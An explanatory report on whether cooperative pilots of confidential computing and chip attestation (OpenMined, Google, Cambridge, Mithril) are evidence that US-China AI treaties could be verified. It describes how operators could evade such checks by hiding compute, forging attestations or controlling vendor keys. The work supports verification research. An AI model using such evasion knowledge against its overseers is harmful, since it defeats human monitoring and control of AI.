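# Do demonstrations with willing chip operators count as evidence for AI treaty verification?

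## The question and the terms needed to follow it

AI treaty verification means checking whether a state is complying with an agreement on artificial intelligence when that state may be trying to hide a violation. No treaty between rival powers yet limits how they develop AI. Researchers are studying verification anyway, because a government is unlikely to accept a limit that its rival could break undetected. Some methods rely on the chips that run AI models. Many modern processors contain security hardware that can produce a signed record of the software they load while keeping the data inside them encrypted. Cloud companies already sell this feature to customers with sensitive data, and several groups have tried using it to let an AI developer prove something about a model to an outsider without handing the model over.

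These trials have been cooperative demonstrations, pilots in which every party wants the test to succeed and none tries to cheat. Suppose an AI laboratory and a government institute run one together. The laboratory loads a secret model onto a chip, and the institute loads secret test questions onto the same chip. The chip runs the questions through the model and returns a score, with a signed record of the program that produced it. Both sides check the record and find it correct. The nonprofit OpenMined has run a pilot of this general kind. Does the result make it more likely that the United States could check what China's data centers are computing, or that China could check what American data centers are computing?

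Some analysts count a successful joint test as evidence because a treaty would need working parts and the test shows that one of them works. Others reply that everyone involved wanted the record to be correct, so the test gives no information about a chip owner who tries to forge one. Both sides accept that the test succeeded, but they disagree about how likely it would have been to succeed if the technology were useless against a determined cheat. If it would have been just as likely to succeed, the test is weak evidence about treaties, however good the engineering.

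### Operators, provers, verifiers and threat models

The operator is whoever owns or runs the chips and has physical access to them. The prover is the party that must show it keeps a rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. In the joint test, the laboratory might be both operator and prover, or the two partners might rent a machine from a cloud company, which would be the operator. Under a treaty, China would be the prover for data centers on its soil, Chinese companies would operate the chips, and the United States would be the verifier. In a reciprocal agreement, each state would be both a prover and a verifier.

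A threat model specifies which attackers, with which powers, a system should withstand. A safe's rating is similar. If a safe is rated to resist hand tools for fifteen minutes, a buyer can't infer from the rating whether it would resist a burglar with a cutting torch and two days to work. To test a system against its threat model, its makers or buyers can use a red team, people whose job is to attack the system and find its weaknesses. In a cooperative demonstration, nobody is trying to defeat the system.

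### How a chip attests to its software

Confidential computing means running a program in a hardware-isolated, encrypted part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, that the operator should not be able to read or alter. On an ordinary cloud machine, a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among customers and can read each customer's memory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how enclaves usually prevent this. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, using a key that the hardware generates at start-up and that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory and can see which addresses the program uses, but it sees the data only in encrypted form. Early enclaves protected a single application written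 for the purpose. Newer ones from AMD and Intel protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside with little change.

Remote attestation is a report, signed by the chip, that shows a distant customer which software the chip loaded. With encryption alone, the customer would have to trust the operator's claim that the enclave exists and contains the right program.

At the factory, the chip's vendor fuses a unique secret key into the silicon, and that key certifies the attestation keys that will later sign reports. The vendor also issues certificates, which are signed statements that such a key belongs to a genuine chip. A chain of these certificates leads back to a master key that the vendor guards. The root of trust is the set of keys and hardware that must be trustworthy for an attestation to mean anything.

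When a machine starts, its software loads in layers. Code in read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, which wakes up the memory and attached devices. The firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and applications such as an AI model come last. In a measured boot, the machine computes a hash of each layer as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file: the same file always gives the same hash, and a file with one altered character gives a different one. The chip then folds each hash into a protected register, usually by this rule:

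R_new = H(R_old ‖ h)

Here h is the hash of the next layer, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final number, called the measurement, depends on every layer and on the order in which they loaded. An operator who loads a modified kernel gets a different number and has no practical way to change it to the right one. For a confidential virtual machine, the measurement covers the layers inside the protected area. It excludes the operator's hypervisor because the design assumes that the hypervisor may be hostile.

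The verifier now sends the machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip puts the nonce, the measurement and its firmware version into a report and signs it with the attestation key. Because the nonce is fresh, the operator cannot pass off last month's report as today's. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates up to the vendor's master key. Without that chain, as Gloria Z points out, the verifier knows only that some key signed some hash. The firmware version must have no known security holes, and the measurement must match the value that the agreed program should give. Somebody must also have read the program's source code beforehand and confirmed that it produces this measurement, because otherwise a match shows only that an unknown program is running unaltered.

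The owners of secret data release it only after these checks, through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. In the joint test, the laboratory would release the key that decrypts its model, and the institute would release the key to its questions, each after checking the report itself. The checks come first because a model loaded before anyone had accepted the report would be held temporarily in an unverified machine.

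Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory is outside the main processor's enclave. Nvidia's H100, a GPU built for AI work, therefore has a confidential mode with its own key and certificates. The GPU and the main processor encrypt the connection between them, and the main processor can attach the GPU's report to its own.

An attestation describes one enclave at the moment it started, but verifying a treaty would require more. Gloria Z supposes that each company declares the computations its data centers run, much as states declare nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Verifiers must then check that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the list is complete. Attestation bears directly on the first two checks, as does recomputation, which means running a declared computation again and comparing the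 results.

Completeness is the assurance that the prover has declared all of its computing, and a valid attestation helps much less with this. The operator's hypervisor could start a second virtual machine beside the attested one and run a forbidden program in it, and neither enclave would hold any trace of the other. An attestation from a known chip also wouldn't reveal a warehouse of unknown chips. Gloria Z calculates that in a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, a hidden 1% of capacity provides 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, an operator would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a little under four months.

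### A cloud customer and a rival state

Chip makers developed this technology for customers who distrust a cloud company. The dispute is about whether it would also work between states that distrust each other.

| | Customer and cloud company | State and rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware | The cloud company | The state under inspection, or companies subject to its laws |
| Who made it | An outside vendor that wants to keep both as customers | Possibly a vendor based in one of the two states and exposed to its government |
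| Whose secrets are in the enclave | Mostly the customer's | Mostly those of the state under inspection |
| What cheating would gain | Lower costs, or a look at the customer's data | A secret lead in a technology that both states tie to national security |
| What the cheater can draw on | A dishonest employee, or at most a company's engineers | Intelligence services, specialist laboratories, leverage over vendors and time to prepare |

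People compare the two cases because the party under suspicion holds the hardware in both columns. But the original threat model for trusted hardware was a software attack, for instance by an administrator with full control of the operating system. Cloud companies add locked cages and security cameras to guard against an employee who might open the case and probe the wiring. Under a treaty, those cages and cameras belong to the party under suspicion. Gloria Z includes physical attacks, which researchers have already carried out on current chips, in the treaty threat model.

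Treaty verification also changes who the data must be hidden from. A cloud customer wants the enclave to hide data from the operator. An inspected state would want to hide its models from the foreign verifier, and would have no reason to fear its own operator. The verifier needs the enclave to prevent the operator from falsifying the record. A demonstration that secrets stayed secret may reassure the inspected state, but it gives much less assurance to the state that has to rely on the report.

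The vendor's position may be the largest difference. Anyone who controls the vendor's master key, or can extract a chip's own key, can in principle sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. A bank that rents cloud machines seldom worries that Intel will forge certificates to deceive it, but two rival governments would have to. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under license is the H200, and Chinese orders are few because China is trying to build its own chips. An inspector in a Chinese data center might therefore find American chips with certificates from a company under American law, or Chinese chips with certificates from a company under Chinese law. Either way, one side has grounds for suspicion.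 Gloria Z thinks relying exclusively on vendors from a single country would probably be unacceptable, but does not conclude that enclaves are useless for treaties. The same study describes most of their security flaws as fixable, given years of attack and repair, and completeness and the vendors' control of keys as problems that still lack a settled design.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

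On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", that is, to control the speed at which AI systems take over the building of their successors. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories are not asking any company to slow down now, but want the option to exist. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, since less cautious rivals would gain ground, and that the laboratories want a neutral way to confirm that a slowdown is happening everywhere.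 Confirming a slowdown between the United States and China would amount to treaty verification. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article written in response to the statement, reaches the same conclusion.

The two governments are talking about AI again after a two-year gap. They agreed to open a dialogue when President Trump visited China in May 2026. Chinese scholars welcomed the news cautiously (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, warned that China would not accept compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Any verification scheme would have to meet that condition. A first session took place in September within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington,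 the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

In August the think tank IFP had urged Washington to use this dialogue to prepare verification measures. The agenda Bessent described in November was narrower. It covered communication about serious incidents and exchanges on how to test models before release, with no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI (Xiong, ed., *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither that account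 nor AsiaOne's mentions inspection of data centers, and neither makes clear whether the separate November round took place. The presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle import duties and a tariff truce.

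## What the demonstrations did and what they measured

The engineering available to American and Chinese negotiators so far consists of a few small trials. OpenMined ran the one closest to an inspection between institutions in 2024, with staff from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Several analysts have since cited this trial as progress toward treaty verification.

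### Two organizations and one enclave

An evaluator with confidential tests and a developer with a confidential model each take a risk by sharing anything with the other. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tested whether two organizations with their own secrecy requirements could agree on a computation and run it together in an enclave. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this before with the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100.

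The equipment was in three places. Anthropic and the institute each set up a small cluster of servers with at least two machines, eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Each cluster ran a Datasite, a server in OpenMined's PySyft software that stores an organization's confidential files and controls what outsiders may compute with them. The third was an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud that combined an H100 with an AMD processor. To connect the three, the parties had to open their firewalls to one another and approve each connection.

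The pilot used public material in place of each organization's secrets. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's unpublished models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Because a leak would have harmed neither organization, the pilot could not show how carefully either would have examined the enclave before trusting it with real secrets.

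A researcher from either organization could start an evaluation. The researcher first looked at mock assets (an invented model and invented test rows in the same format as the originals), so that code that worked on them would also work on the real ones. The researcher then wrote the evaluation in Python and submitted it with policies on what the code could take in, how it could run and who would receive the output. Reviewers at Anthropic and at the institute read the code and the policies separately. The software checked the enclave's attestation automatically before any operation, and the reviewers could repeat the check themselves. Each side signed the code without seeing the other's data, and a shared log let both review every recorded action.

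After both approved, the researcher started the run. The two Datasites sent the model and the questions to the enclave through encrypted channels. The enclave ran the questions through the model, and only the researcher received the results. The enclave then shut down and erased whatever remained in it.

With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. Trask and colleagues attach little importance to the shorter figure. They attribute it to immature code, since the GPU's confidential mode reduces speed by less than 5%. They regard the other 27 minutes as the main result and want later work to shorten them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) makes the related point that routine outside scrutiny of AI will require streamlined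 bureaucratic procedures as well as scalable technical infrastructure.

These measurements reflect the pilot's purpose, which was to judge how far the participants trusted the arrangement, how much work the software required of them and how long each organization needed to obtain internal approval. Trask and colleagues write that the pilot "is not about the attestation process". The hardware did sign attestation reports, and Nvidia's and Microsoft's online services checked them, but Trask and colleagues describe no attempt to get a forged report or altered software past those services. If the services had accepted any report, the call would probably have gone the same way. Microsoft also operated the machine, so its own service checked part of the evidence about Microsoft. Trask and colleagues point out that another organization could run that service, though the parties would then have to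 trust that organization.

They also acknowledge other weaknesses. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a realistic test. The trial was also tiny, and a bigger one would create new ways for information to leak, because the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster can reveal something about the model they are running. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for a simple signal like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website. Nvidia's GPU enclave was still in public beta and had been through much less testing by attackers than processor enclaves had.

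### Real secrets on Google's cloud

OpenMined later acknowledged that the 2024 test had missed its central goal, because neither organization had used the enclave to protect anything confidential. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the next attempt, which did protect confidential material. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with questions that Google could not see. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies.

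The demonstrations were meant to protect the integrity of the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has seen the questions in training to a student who has peeked at an exam. AVERI took its questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed, part of a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. These questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute supplied its own private questions on harmful content in a local setting. The AVERI test ran in Google's cloud on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, attached to an Intel processor with a confidential mode.

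AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run and then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public learned that the procedure ran to completion with real secrets on both sides, but nobody published a safety score for Gemini. Even the overhead figure in the technical report, again under 5%, comes from Nvidia's earlier work on the H100 rather than the pilot.

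In 2024 both sides could read all the code. This is harder with a commercial model, because the program that runs the model contains trade secrets too. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty with the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. An enclave makes this easy. The two agree on a short open program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Both check the attestation, and each enters a number. But the method depends on both having read the program. If one of them could hide part of it, the hidden part might copy the other's number and send it out.

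The solution is to break the hidden code into operations too basic to contain secrets. Even an original neural network consists of steps such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers, which open-source libraries supply. The developer can black out the lines that show how these steps fit together. A tool then confirms that the blacked-out lines call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can access a computer network. The evaluator learns that the code cannot send the questions out, without learning how the model works.

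Google could apply this only in part, because rebuilding the Gemini software entirely from open-source operations would have taken too much engineering. Some proprietary functions remained that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against a list. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. Attestation has two further gaps. First, nobody outside Google can rebuild a given version of the enclave's operating system and get the same measurement, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. The operating system's source code is open, though, its measurements are published, and outsiders have validated the build process. Second, Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

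Google therefore owned the model, operated the chips and helped to check the evidence. As Trask and colleagues present them, enclaves still require some trust. They argue that a cloud company that wanted to cheat would need the chip maker's help, so an evaluator who thinks such collusion unlikely can rely on the result. This seems a reasonable risk for a safety benchmark, since the worst likely outcome is a spoiled set of questions and some embarrassment for Google. The same risk would be much harder to justify between rival states.

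As in 2024, legal agreements and code review took longer than the computing. Others are building on the same software. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), describes aims but not results. MLCommons has separately tested encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's enclaves.

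### Linking a test result to the model in use

A list of permitted functions protects the evaluator's questions, but it does not by itself establish that the model in the enclave is the one the company offers to its customers. A treaty verifier would care about that at least as much as about protecting the questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype at the University of Cambridge to address this problem.

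Their protocol has an optional first step, in which an enclave compresses the developer's model so that it will fit in limited memory, and signs a statement that ties the hash of the compressed version to the hash of the original. For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where malicious code in the model or the test can't tamper with the rest of the system. It then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to a single score, and publishes the statement in a public log. Later, a member of the public can send a question to a model in another enclave and receive a signed reply, which covers

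H(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

where M is the model, p the question, x the answer and R the audit score. If the hash of M matches the one in the public log, the answer came from the model that the auditor tested.

The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Amazon's enclaves do not include GPUs, so the model ran in compressed form on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversation, and repeated the test on three machines without enclaves.

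| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but the cost more than doubled because Amazon's enclaves need a larger rented machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave. Running without a GPU increased the cost much more. Schnabl and colleagues say their audits cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio fits the ordinary four-core machine. At the prices they list, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but leave building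 it to future work.

The protocol's threat model is more demanding than the cloud customer's. It includes attackers with physical access or administrator rights, who can copy memory, return a machine to an earlier state or infer secrets from its behavior. The argument that the system withstands them rests on its design, which uses encrypted memory and isolated virtual machines. The experiments measured speed, cost and test scores. They show that the protocol is affordable for small models, but they didn't test whether it withstands an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

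The prototype also depends on trusting Amazon, which supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so that each user can rely on whichever vendor they trust. This would suit two states that distrust each other's chip makers, and it would make the score harder to forge. But the model and the questions would then be inside every vendor's enclave, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

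### A leased model on a borrower's machine

In these trials the enclave was in a cloud company's data center. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and the start-up Mithril Security had already looked at a case closer to a treaty, in which the party under suspicion holds the machine. In the institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), a "custodian" owns a powerful model and a "borrower" wants to run it on its own premises. The custodian wants to stop the borrower from copying the model, get reliable figures on how much the borrower uses it, and be able to switch it off.

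Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a proof of concept in which the custodian ships the borrower a server with an Intel SGX enclave, an early type that protects a single application. The enclave starts without a model and sends an attestation to the custodian's own server. The custodian sends the model only after checking the attestation.

From then on, the enclave needs permission from the custodian's server before it answers any query. The custodian sets a limit on the number of queries in advance, and once the borrower's users have reached it, the enclave rejects further queries until the custodian grants more. To switch the model off, the custodian shuts down its own server, so the design doesn't need a special command that can reach into the borrower's building. The borrower can't get around this by cutting the network cable, because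 the enclave would still be unable to get permission.

The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It showed a user running out of queries, and the enclave refusing requests after the custodian's server had gone down. In both cases the software worked as its makers intended. The demonstration did not test the guarantee that matters most to the custodian, which is that a borrower who has the server cannot extract the model. That guarantee follows from Intel's design. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the system was not necessarily ready for use, partly because it ran on slow processors and certain hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. A dishonest borrower could attempt those attacks because it would have the server.

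The project builds on BlindAI, a Mithril program that the security firm Quarkslab had already audited. That audit is the closest the project has to outside scrutiny. It is useful evidence about BlindAI's code, but much weaker evidence about whether the system could withstand a borrower with laboratory equipment. The published instructions for trying the system use Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft holds the hardware instead of a suspicious borrower. Even the international example involves friendly parties, with the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries.

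The telemetry also counts only queries to the leased model inside one enclave, so it can't show whether the borrower runs anything else.

### Scale and physical access

The largest of these trials used one GPU. Frontier models need many GPUs working together. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current versions of confidential computing were typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models, whose parameters fill several terabytes of memory, or for training at large scale. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many GPUs as their next milestone.

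All four trials also dealt with finished models. They checked what a model answered, how often someone used it or which version had earned a score. Verifying a treaty that limited AI development would also require checking training, which occupies far more chips for weeks or months. The workshop summary lists evidence about training, including how much computing it used, as a direction for future research.

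The identity of the operator also limits the evidence. Microsoft, Google and Amazon housed the machines during the cloud trials. All three sell confidential computing, so they had good commercial reasons to want the enclaves to work, and they had no reason to forge a report. None of the accounts describes a red team attacking the system on trial, although independent red teams have examined other pilots, from Lucid Computing and Amodo. The table lists the four trials by date.

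| Who ran it | Hardware | Model and size | Property tested | Did anyone try to break it? | Who had physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, 2023 | Intel processor with SGX enclave | COVIDNet, an image model; size not given | Query limits and an off-switch for a leased model | No attack reported; Quarkslab had audited the parent software | The borrower in the design; Microsoft under the published instructions |
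| OpenMined with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | One Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | Joint approval of a confidential evaluation | No attack reported | Microsoft |
| University of Cambridge researchers, 2025 | Amazon Nitro enclave, no GPU | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | A public, signed link between a model and its test score | No attack reported; security argued from the design | Amazon |
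| Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | One Nvidia H100 and an Intel processor | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite; size not given, fits on one GPU | Evaluation with real secrets on both sides | No attack reported | Google, which also owned the model |

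## How policy analyses have cited the demonstrations

Few policy analyses cite a demonstration directly. The clearest example is *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), an April article for the national-security website Lawfare. It uses the 2024 OpenMined pilot as evidence that AI verification can already protect secrets. Other analysts judge readiness from the features of existing chips, designs not yet built, or earlier reports.

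An analyst might cite a trial to show that something can be built, to win funding for more work, or to argue that states could verify a treaty. A trial among willing participants is direct evidence that something can be built, and it can reasonably support a request for research funding. To argue that states could verify a treaty, the analyst also needs evidence about what a state could do to hardware it controls.

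### The OpenMined pilot in an argument about treaties

Harack, who is affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, first describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on its own secret data and prove the result to another. Harack then says that if the United States and China agreed to a treaty on AI oversight, they could check each other without revealing their secrets. In the next paragraph, Harack claims that this kind of verification "is already possible for AI" and gives the pilot as the example.

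Harack writes that OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute showed that each side could check the code before it ran on "private data from multiple organizations". This is accurate about the code checks but wrong about the data, because the demonstration used public material in place of private data.

When the article appeared, OpenMined had not yet run such a test with real secrets on both sides. OpenMined describes the Google trials, announced four months later, as the world's first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Those trials make Harack's claim accurate for one small commercial model and two cooperative evaluators.

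Harack also writes that the approach "could be applied at scale today". The context is AI companies that agree to work with oversight bodies such as safety institutes, so the claim assumes participants who want the process to succeed. Even with such participants, it goes beyond the evidence. Trask and colleagues wrote that the purpose of the 2024 pilot "was not to demonstrate scale". They left open how a cluster of enclaves would schedule a large job, and how the parties would follow its progress and negotiate the cost of the computing. The claim is plausible if Harack means only that more companies and evaluators could repeat small tests, but it does not hold for the largest models, which need many GPUs.

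The pilot is not enough to support two other claims in the article. Harack suggests that regulators could learn whether a developer's training data contain dangerous knowledge, but Trask and colleagues tested only inference, the running of a finished model. Harack also writes that the checking party can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. Attestation verifies the code, but a separate record is needed to show that a company loaded its real data and not a harmless substitute. Harack adds such a record in a design later in the article.

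Several paragraphs after mentioning the pilot, Harack considers a stronger adversary. Schemes built on confidential computing are probably good enough for commercial models, but companies did not design them to keep out the great powers. If the United States or China tried hard to break the current versions, Harack writes, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them". This caveat applies directly to the treaty that introduced the pilot, though Harack does not connect the two.

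The caveat is also mainly about secrecy. Harack asks whether an enclave could protect a state's most valuable information, but a treaty verifier would worry at least as much that the state running the chips might forge the report. Harack's remedy is a much more secure system, including a data center overseen by both sides, that would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The article as a whole presents the pilot as a start for commercial verification and leaves the hardest treaty cases to a system that does not exist yet, although the two sentences a reader is most likely to quote suggest more than that.

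### The Oxford report behind the article

The article builds on *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, with authors at more than a dozen other institutions. The executive summary names no demonstration. It rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

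| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
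| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The executive summary also reports that many AI agreements "could be implemented verifiably today". According to the ratings, these are mostly agreements to share or pool something. A treaty to control the pace of AI development would belong in the row on data centers, where the answer for today is no. Quoting the finding without the ratings would therefore give the wrong answer for that kind of treaty.

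The article's greater confidence comes mostly from using the word "verification" more broadly. The Oxford report uses it to mean states checking one another's compliance with an agreement, while the article also includes a company proving something to an evaluator it has chosen to work with. The difference does not reflect a new experiment, because OpenMined had run the pilot the year before the report came out.

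The report's "yes" for data centers depends on a particular design, which works in four steps:

1. While the prover's computations run, the hardware produces a cryptographic commitment for each one. This is a short string that fixes the code and data without revealing them.
2. Later, the prover takes the code and data to a neutral data center that both states have built and guard together.
3. Machines there compare the code and data with the commitments, which exposes any substitution.
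4. The verifier's secret tests then run on the code and data, and only the results leave the building.

Either of two technologies could produce the commitments. One is confidential computing, and Harack and colleagues think it could be rolled out quickly because some leading chips already include it. The other is new hardware that would record the traffic between chips. It would use mature components, but its cost, difficulty and timetable are still unclear. Two states could use both technologies so that a flaw in one root of trust would not compromise the whole system.

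With either technology, Harack and colleagues assume that both states inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously to prevent tampering. Trask and colleagues describe no physical inspection of the machine in Microsoft's data center, so the pilot provides no evidence about this condition. It is more useful as evidence about joint code review, which the Oxford design also needs. The Oxford list of future research begins with how well confidential computing would resist "extremely sophisticated cyber attacks".

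### Demonstrations as proof that something can be built

The people who ran the trials mostly make modest claims about them. Trask and colleagues started from the problem that nobody had shown secure computing to be practical for AI evaluations between organizations, and a completed run is good evidence that it is.

The summary is less careful about what was secret. It calls the model an open-source proxy but describes the questions only as an "AISI-hosted CAMEL-bio dataset", which a reader who did not know that CAMEL-bio is public could easily take for the institute's confidential material. It also states that the method used the enclave to maintain "data and model privacy throughout the evaluation process", although neither the data nor the model was private. Only the section on the experiment explains that the sensitive assets were simulated, so Harack's mistake about private data would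 be easy to make from the summary alone.

The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* gives the leased-model demonstration with Mithril Security the more ambitious aim of showing how AI policies can be enforced "with cryptographic guarantees". The scenario involves an "untrusted party", which is closer to the adversary in a treaty than anything in the OpenMined pilot. But nobody attacked the query limits or the off-switch, so the demonstration is evidence only that a developer can build such controls.

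OpenMined's policy paper, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems*, presents its software as infrastructure for outside researchers who need to study AI systems without seeing everything inside them. Under an agreement with OpenMined, the US standards agency NIST plans to run evaluations with the software and use the findings to develop voluntary standards and best practices. The pilots are relevant evidence for both uses, since a company that follows a voluntary standard has chosen to cooperate, as the pilot participants did.

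*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the most international of these documents. Singapore's government convened the research agenda, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at American and Chinese AI companies and at government safety institutes. It says that outside auditors would ideally test a model without seeing its parameters, while the developer would not see the tests. It states that methods for building secure audit infrastructure "are known to be possible" but cites no trial for this, and it acknowledges a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place. The agenda came out in July 2026, and the Google trials provided a working example the following month.

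Casper and Mindermann then extend the argument to treaties. "Given trusted hardware", they write, features built into chips can show who is running what, where and how much, and the parties to an international agreement could rely on the result. They cite Harack and colleagues and other policy reports for this, but no demonstration. By starting from trusted hardware, they assume an answer to the hardest question between rival states, which is whose hardware both could trust. They keep part of the Oxford report's caveat about inspected and monitored machines but leave out its "no" for today. They are more cautious in a later passage on monitoring the use of AI, where they say such mechanisms can help check international agreements if implemented successfully, and warn that adversaries can get around most monitoring methods.

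### Demonstrations and the case for more funding

The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes the most detailed case for research funding in its 2026 report on automated AI research, and it cites no completed pilot as proof that verification works. People arguing for research funding have little reason to exaggerate what a pilot achieved, because their case depends on the technology being promising but unfinished. IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic counts, and that most of the promising methods have no working prototype. The technologies it wants developed include a more robust version of Nvidia's confidential computing.

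IFP expects that a reliable international agreement today would probably require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting data centers down. Intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the work of confirming that the other side was complying.

IFP therefore proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to develop verification tools. The consortium would give engineers real AI hardware to tamper with and break, which is expensive because a single rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million. It would also run a contest between teams that each control a small cluster of AI chips. The teams would sign mock agreements, for instance to run finished models but not train new ones. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

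Such a contest would include an operator with a reason to cheat, which the OpenMined, Google, Cambridge and Mithril trials lacked. But IFP warns in a footnote that a mock competition could not match the attacks that the best state agencies would attempt against a real treaty. It adds in another footnote that hands-on attacks would probably not reveal a weakness that depended on blackmailing an employee or hiding a back door in the hardware. IFP wants expert judges to look for those weaknesses on paper before the contest starts.

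Ammann and Dalrymple also ask for public support in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by IFP. They propose an open research program, run either like a program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, or as an organization set up around this one technical goal. They list many benefits, including easier compliance with regulation, protection for trade secrets and less risk when AI spreads to more users. They describe these as benefits the finished technology would bring, which is consistent with asking for money to build it.

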